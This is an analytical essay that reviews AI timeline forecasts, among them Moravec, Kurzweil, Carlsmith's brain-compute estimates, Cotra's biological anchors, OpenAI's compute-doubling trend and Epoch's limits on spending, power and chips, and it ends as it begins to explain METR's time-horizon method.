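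Moravec forecast when the hardware would arrive. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that at the then-current rate, the water would cover the peaks within another half century, which means by about 2048.

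Moravec argued that fifty years of research had produced machines that barely matched an insect because AI researchers had not benefited from the growth in computer power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank and more research groups shared it, so each bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to these programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

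In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computer was supposed to determine progress. Hanson pointed out that if it was the median researcher's, a field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Moravec maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. Hanson meant his suggestion as a challenge, but the field has since moved partway towards it, as a handful of companies train the largest models.

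### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power from its parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power around 2023, although elsewhere in the essay he says around 2020.

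Kurzweil set a much higher target but still named the same decade because he believed the doubling time was getting shorter. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, and the line bent upwards, which indicates superexponential growth. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He also had a model to explain this acceleration.

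Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the doubling time shrink he adds total spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially:

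rate of growth of W = constant × N × V

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time falls by the same percentage every year. Kurzweil's equation does give the faster growth he claims, but the solution he prints is wrong because its exponent grows only with the square of time. In this model the acceleration comes entirely from rising spending, so the doubling time would stop shrinking if spending levelled off.

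The curve he fitted to the data is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil's curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. This shortening has little effect on his date for $1,000 of computing to match one human brain. That required 23 doublings from the curve's level in 2000, which at a constant doubling time of about 14 months would have taken until late 2027, about four years later than with a shrinking one. The effect is much larger for his next milestone, when $1,000 buys computing equal to all human brains together. He dated that to 2049, but at the constant rate of 2000 it would arrive around 2068.

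Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, with microscopic robots in the blood vessels scanning every connection by 2030. He therefore set a later date for human-level AI than for the hardware, and he has kept to it. He told Fortune in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) that he had "consistently said 2029". According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the milestone in his 2005 book is a computer passing the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing with it cannot tell it from a person.

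### Scoring the hardware and the capability

Moravec's forecasts of processing speed have held up well. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that in 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost about $10,000. That was ten times the speed Moravec's 1988 book had forecast at that price for 2020 or 2030. Some gaming graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 now exceed 10¹⁴ operations per second at the reduced precision AI programs use, which meets his 1998 forecast. However, such a card has only around 16 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec's figure was 100,000 gigabytes.

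Kurzweil's forecast for the largest machines was nearly right. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and they did around 2012. His forecast for a $1,000 computer has failed. On the same generous count, $1,000 still buys only about a hundredth of the computing power he predicted, three years after his target date. He thought the doubling time was shrinking, but it grew longer, partly because clock speeds stopped rising a few years after he wrote. He had expected that transistors could shrink no further by 2019, and that a new technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, would then take over and improve faster.

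Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is harder to score because the date is still to come, but it looks much less eccentric now than it did then. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the leading models now complete tasks that take skilled people hours. Language models can also pass Turing tests that last a few minutes. But surveyed experts put stricter versions of human-level AI in the 2040s or around 2050, and no robot matches an ordinary person's physical skills.

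If 2029 turns out to be right, it will be for different reasons than Kurzweil gave. Companies trained today's models on huge clusters of chips rather than cheap personal computers, and nobody scanned a brain to do it. Kurzweil overestimated how fast computing would become cheaper, which would make his date too early, and he left out how much more than $1,000 somebody would be willing to spend, which would make it too late. He deserves credit for expecting, in the same essay, that computers would learn by reading all of the world's literature, which is close to how language models learn.

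Moravec came closer still when he wrote that robot makers would process large training sets on big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the result into every robot. A machine a thousand times faster than his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

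Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ by about 2005 without producing human-level AI, which is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that human-level AI follows once a computer is fast enough. Moravec had foreseen this, because he thought nobody would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to doing what a person could do. That may well be why no one tried, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would have known what to run.

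### How the estimate of the brain moves the date

After consulting more than thirty experts, Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (simple arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. One method, which Kurzweil used in rough form, estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Moravec's method scales up from a part of the brain whose function machines can already reproduce. Carlsmith gives Moravec's method less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may work quite differently from the retina. He also considers an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum of energy per operation, and, briefly, an approach based on how much information the brain moves around.

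He finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall inside the plausible range. That range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which take about 27 years at a two-year doubling time. The table starts from the V100's price in 2020, equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000, and shows when $1,000 would buy each target.

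| Target (FLOP/s) | Whose figure | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2023 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2027 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2031 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 2033 | 2047 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 2047 | 2073 |

Starting from a gaming card instead would make most of these dates several years earlier. Kurzweil wrote that even if estimates of the brain were wrong by orders of magnitude, his prediction would shift by only a few years. That is roughly true in the third column, but much less so in the last.

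Carlsmith attaches two warnings to all such figures. First, each is an amount that would probably be enough with the right software, not the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. Second, training a system takes much more computation than running it. One image-recognition network he cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A forecast based only on the computation needed to run a brain therefore omits most of what is required.

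### Cotra's biological anchors

In her report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra tried to include that cost. She estimated how much training compute (the total number of operations used in training) a transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. For the first estimate, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

The human lifetime anchor is the amount of computing a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons, and comes to more than 10⁴⁰ operations. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The other three anchors assume a neural network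 that needs about as much computing to run as the brain does, and estimate how much data it would have to learn from. They differ in how long the model must work on each example before its performance can be measured, which is seconds for one, something like hours or weeks for another, and years for the third. Longer examples make training require more computing.

The evolution anchor is at least 10¹⁶ times the lifetime anchor, a difference of 53 doublings. Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution, with most of the weight on the neural-network anchors in the middle. GPT-3's training computation was within a factor of ten of the lifetime figure in 2020, and larger models have since passed that figure without being human-level by most definitions. Cotra had given this anchor little weight and adjusted it upwards on the assumption that machines learn less efficiently than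 children.

For the second part, she multiplied three growing quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

The third factor reflects improved methods, which let a later model reach the same ability with fewer operations. When growing quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the combined doubling time d follows from the separate ones:

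1/d = 1/d(spending) + 1/d(price) + 1/d(algorithms)

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's doubling times from 2025 onward as 2.5 years for spending, 2.5 years for operations per dollar and 2 to 3.5 years for algorithms. Together, these make effective compute double every 9 to 11 months.

Cotra expected this growth to slow. Spending on one training run cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so she capped it at 1% of the largest country's GDP, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Once spending growth slows to that rate, the combined doubling time lengthens to between 13 and 16 months. A forecast built from inputs can include a slowdown like this before it appears in the data, as Moore's did in 1975.

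With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to 2040, partly because computing was cheaper than she had assumed. The newest chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, big companies paid a half to a third of the prices she had assumed, and programmers kept chips busy half the time instead of a third. Together these corrections come to roughly a factor of ten, which equals only about three years of growth at her combined doubling time.

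More of the change came from a lower target. In 2020 Cotra had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up the rest. She also thought such a system would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, a requirement that had been her main reason for expecting long and expensive training. She had also become more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which pointed towards a later date.

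### Assumed and measured growth

Cotra's growth rates can be checked, though nobody yet knows whether her target was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about long-term dangers. Some of the questions matched Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

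| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute a task requires to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

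Most of the forty-year gap comes from the first two rows, with spending contributing more than prices. The algorithms row is a loose comparison, since the tournament asked only about image recognition. The superforecasters also did not believe the model's output. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median in a survey after the tournament was 3.75%. That survey defined transformative AI as the world economy growing more than 15% in a year. Its estimate for such growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than the estimate for 2070 even though the period is longer, so these small probabilities should not carry much weight.

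By 2023, according to estimates from the research group Epoch, computing was already cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected, though Cotra's forecast was much closer. The largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters had forecast for the end of 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had forecast for 2025.

The tournament's organisers scored the first 38 resolved questions in 2025. On four measures of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts in the subject 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across all subjects, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a simple rule that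 extended the current trend. This supports trend forecasts, but the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, and none of the questions reached more than about three years ahead.

Cotra's largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander revisited her report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 6.5 months. By Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, doubling every 3.5 months.

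The forecasts assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured gain was threefold. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model did not include. Cotra and Davidson were close to correct about the growth of spending and about prices.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasoning. Her main source compared image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computing needed to match the 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like that one but not yet at transformative AI. Even the unadjusted 16-month halving time, a gain of about 70%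 a year, was far too slow, and her adjustment made the estimate slower still. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simple improvements had already been made, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

The choice of growth rate moves the date by ten years. Alexander describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because growth slows down in her model. Crox reran Davidson's more detailed model with Epoch's numbers and got 2030.

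Astral Codex Ten takes this as a partial vindication, since correcting a couple of inputs yields a date that matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, so its agreement with the corrected date is weak evidence for either. The 10.7-fold figure also comes from five years of an investment boom, and Cotra chose lower long-run rates partly because she expected booms to end.

Readers could change the report's inputs and see the effect. But as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research observed, the report used single values for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress, although both were uncertain. This made the model overconfident. If it had allowed for the possibility of faster algorithmic progress, its estimated chance of arrival by 2030 would have been well above 8%.

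### Whether the brain constrains the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to this approach in 2021. He argued that the computing an intelligent machine needs depends on how it works, and that a machine built on different principles from the brain might need vastly more or vastly less. Even an accurate measurement of the brain's computation would therefore not establish how much such a machine needs. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could build an aeroplane with any amount of material, but many people could by 1920.

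Cotra's model allows for better methods through its factor for algorithmic progress, and it spreads its target over many orders of magnitude because she too doubted any single comparison. If the brain shows that some amount of computing is enough, it also provides evidence about the latest plausible date, even if a cleverer method arrives first. Astral Codex Ten adds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing and from improvements that researchers can express as a multiple of computing power, as Cotra assumed.

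Yudkowsky had a further argument, which has held up better. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look hard for new ones and probably find them sooner, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's whichever route succeeded. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this was basically right, though so far progress has come from existing methods. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and maintains that the objection to the method still stands, because estimating the compute required is the hard part of the problem and Cotra got it badly wrong. It is early to say she got it wrong, since no one has yet built the system whose compute she was estimating. But the point about what is hard seems fair, because her model's later success was in forecasting the growth of the inputs, which can be done without mentioning the brain.

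Epoch did something close to this in a model called the Direct Approach. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes it as similar to Cotra's model, except that it gets its target from scaling laws, the measured relations between an AI system's training compute and its performance. With Epoch's default inputs, its median for transformative AI was 2036. That is fourteen years earlier than Cotra's original median, but the difference cannot all be attributed to no longer basing the target on the brain, because Epoch's inputs were also newer.

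A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist made a more mundane complaint, that Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Exponential growth reaches any finite target if there is no deadline. He focused on the wrong input, since the price of computing turned out to matter less than algorithms, but he noticed that one or two growth rates almost entirely determined the forecast. He also mentioned in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin.

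Alexander makes the same observation about the anchors. Removing all of them except a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the required compute moves the date by less than three years, compared with twenty years at a two-year doubling time. A poor estimate of the brain is therefore tolerable only while effective compute keeps growing at something like its recent pace, and part of that growth has come from companies spending more on each successive training run.

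## OpenAI's "AI and Compute": a 3.4-month doubling time that did not last

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, compute doubles seven times in the period Moore's law takes for one doubling. The trend ended almost as soon as they published it.

### The 2018 measurement

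Amodei and Hernandez plotted about fifteen well-known systems, ranging from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from late 2017. For most systems they counted the arithmetic operations directly. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image, each of which counts as two operations. Training takes about three times as much work per image as running the network. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. As a check, they multiplied the speed of AlexNet's two graphics chips by the five and a half days of training, assumed the chips were busy a third of the time, and got nearly the same figure.

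*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure for AlphaGo Zero equivalent to 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 320,000 times AlexNet's total, or 18.3 doublings in just over five years.

Better chips account for only part of the increase. It came mostly from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most projects used between one and eight graphics chips, and by 2016 the large ones used up to a hundred. Going from one chip to a hundred is far cheaper than going from a hundred thousand to ten million.

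OpenAI thought the trend could well last several more years, because the hardware for the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It conceded that cost would eventually limit the growth, and that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Carey quotes a bolder forecast that OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

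### The trend extended to 2026

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, it would have doubled 31.8 times by October 2026, growing by a factor of 3.7 billion. The largest training run would then have used about 6 × 10³² operations. According to a September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings, the largest run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. The trend is too high by a factor of about a million. Developers no longer routinely publish these figures, so there may have been a larger run, but even if it were ten times the size, the trend would still be too high by a factor of about 100,000.

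The predicted run would also be impossible to pay for. Epoch AI's 2023 *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* estimates that a dollar buys roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that price, 6 × 10³² operations would cost $1.5 quadrillion, more than ten times annual world economic output.

The miss is smaller when measured in years. Grok 4's training compute was 11.6 doublings above AlphaGo Zero's. The trend would have reached that level in early 2021, about four and a half years before Grok 4 did. Those doublings took eight months each on average. Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023, when the trend would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations. GPT-4, the largest model at the time, had used about 2 × 10²⁵, one eight-thousandth of that.

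### Two calculations of when the money would run out

Carey published his objection within two months of OpenAI's post. The compute in the largest training run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as the United States had on the Manhattan Project, could afford a $200 billion run and sustain the trend for five or six years. A technology company that put its whole research budget of about $20 billion into one run could sustain it for 3.5 to 4.5 years. (Carey made an error converting the growth rate, and the corrected figures are up to half a year shorter.) Special hardware that made computing another thousand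 times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years.

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with later data in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the amount projected by their trend line. By the end of 2021, the projected amount was nearly 9 × 10²⁵, which would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. On the same trend, one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026.

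Lohn and Musser found that even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of following the trend would pass US GDP by May 2027, only eleven months later than at constant prices. The CSET report also projected that by December 2025 a single model would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips as estimated would delay this by only a year. When compute grows this fast, an error in the ceiling, like an error in the target, moves the date only a little.

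Lohn and Musser's trend line runs well below AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptionally large amount of training compute for its time. Extending the line to October 2026 gives about 10³¹ operations. This is one-sixtieth of the figure extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero, but still some 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

All three were right that the 3.4-month doubling had to end soon, but Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about scale. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and cited experts who doubted that developers could make many more chips work together on such models. Less than two years later, Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A budget ceiling gives the latest date at which a trend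 can break, but not how fast compute will grow afterwards.

### How the choice of models changes the doubling time

AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute for years. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much in 2020, and Alex Lyzhov estimated a doubling time of more than two years from the largest models of 2018 to 2020. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared his estimate with OpenAI's in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and tried to explain why they differed by a factor of seven or more.

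Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that for ordinary systems. In late 2015 a few companies began training much larger models, whose compute started far higher and doubled roughly every ten months. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure was about right for that period. But OpenAI had fitted one line through ordinary early systems and a few enormous late ones. A very large model at the end of the data makes the fitted line steeper, but once later years are added, the same model is near the beginning and makes the line flatter.

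Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates, up to May 2024, and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when they came out. The table gives Epoch's yearly growth rates as doubling times and shows how much compute would grow if each rate lasted ten years.

| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | well-known large runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 40 billion |
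| Lyzhov | the largest runs | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 32 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 2 million |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 4,000 |
| Epoch AI | frontier, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | frontier, with them | 2018–2024 | 7.0 months | 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | all notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 months | 6 billion |
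| Epoch AI | frontier language models | 2020–2024 | 5.2 months | 10 million |

Leaving out two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, changes ten years of growth by a factor of eleven. Excluding them is defensible because, unusually, most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from. But a forecaster in 2018 could not have known that they would turn out to be exceptions. Training compute for notable language models grew about as fast as OpenAI's original trend. Epoch attributes this to catching up, since language models started with little compute and their growth slowed once they reached the frontier around 2020.

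Epoch settled on growth of four to five times a year. Extending this rate from GPT-3 gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations at GPT-4's release, close to the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. The test is a little easy, because the data behind the rate include GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier ones. Extended from GPT-3 to July 2025, those rates give 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Grok 4 falls inside that range, but the range covers a factor of fifty after only five years.

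### Why GPT-5 used less

If training compute had grown four to five times a year since GPT-3, the largest run would by now have used between 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations. Instead, the largest known run has stayed at Grok 4's level for over a year. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship models even fell for a while. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times more compute than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. Epoch estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

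The probable reason is that OpenAI found a better use for its chips. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then learns to give better answers (post-training), for example by practising on problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI believes OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 but had not yet worked out how to use much more compute there productively. Once it had, Epoch expected the next flagship to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

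OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing throughout this period. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. In 2018, OpenAI counted the compute used to train each model because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, so a forecaster relying on that measure would have concluded that progress had reversed.

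### The budget ceiling

Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), counting energy and each run's share of hardware costs.

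If spending starts at $100 billion a year and grows 2.5-fold annually, the date formula gives log(1,000) / log(2.5), or about 7.5 years, until spending reaches $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

A lower starting point delays this less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centres, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of about $35 billion. If the cost of the largest site grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs, it would equal world output in nine years. At the same rate, the cost of a single training run, starting from $1 billion today, would do so in thirteen. So spending cannot keep growing at this pace for twenty years from any of these starting points unless AI makes the economy grow many times faster than it ever has.

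Investors would presumably stop long before that. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* follows Cotra in treating 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of one run. Starting from the $1 billion run, costs would reach that threshold in about six years.

Spending cannot exceed world output, but compute can keep growing after spending reaches that limit. Under Cotra's assumptions about the economy and the price of computing, training compute would then double about every 27 months, compared with about every five months at the recent pace.

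### Building times, power, chips and data

Physical limits are likely to slow growth before the budget does. Larger computing projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how this delay grows with a developer's total investment in compute.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | half a year |
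| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to building time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and this was growing about 2.2-fold annually, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch expects longer building times to push this back to about 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would by itself delay a 67-fold expansion by less than two years. Epoch gets a five-year delay by letting the delays accumulate, arguing that investors will wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Moving the date from 2030 to 2035 lengthens the doubling time for OpenAI's stock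 of hardware from ten and a half months to about twenty.

These times are typical, but they vary. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years. Epoch also thought developers could keep training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by giving them a larger share of existing hardware.

Electricity is a problem mainly because a training run usually needs it all in one place. The largest site in 2025 drew around 300 megawatts, and New Carlisle has about 1,100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that companies may get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites. The largest sites have stopped growing for now. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a 2026 bulletin that also covers data centres, forecasts nothing much larger than xAI's Colossus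 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend as sites at Cedar Rapids and from Meta open. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest in the world.

Developers have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that this contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, and a third of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of 1.7. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading companies' machines grew 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 4.6, close to the measured total. But a run that goes on too long will be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Epoch thinks the lengthening could end around 2027. If it does, and nothing else makes up the difference, the doubling time for training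 compute would rise from about five months to eight.

Chip production is growing more slowly still. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. A training run that grows fivefold a year therefore doubles its share of the world's supply every year, and one that started at 1% would need all of it in under seven years. Developers have room to expand for now, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer's compute can grow faster than the supply until it has taken most of what others are using, after which it can double no faster than every nine months.

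Training data is the one limit that could halt an existing method, since a larger model gains little without more data. The compute for a training run is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, and models learn most efficiently when developers increase both at the same rate, so a fivefold increase in compute needs only about 2.2 times as much data. On this basis, Epoch AI argued in 2023 that data would limit AI less than compute would, and cited an estimate that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. Developers can also reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate new material. Epoch was more worried about kinds of work for which good examples are scarce and expensive to collect, because a shortage of those examples could hold up automation even if internet text never ran out.

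## METR's time horizon: the doubling time and its revisions

Training compute can fall while models improve, as it did with GPT-5, so a forecaster may prefer a measure of what models can do, such as METR's time horizon. METR's 2025 paper put the horizon's doubling time at 207 days, but METR has revised that figure several times since. In January 2026, its estimates ranged from 89 to 196 days, depending on how far back the data went. Using 89 days instead of 196 makes the forecast date for year-long tasks about two years earlier.

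### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems set at eight hours each. It takes about nine minutes to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and about eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

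METR then timed skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or security, on most of the tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the average of their logarithms, converted back). It excluded failed attempts, which were nearly half of all attempts at tasks of a minute or more. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

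Each model attempted every task about eight times, and METR marked each run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, human performance set the pass mark. METR then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

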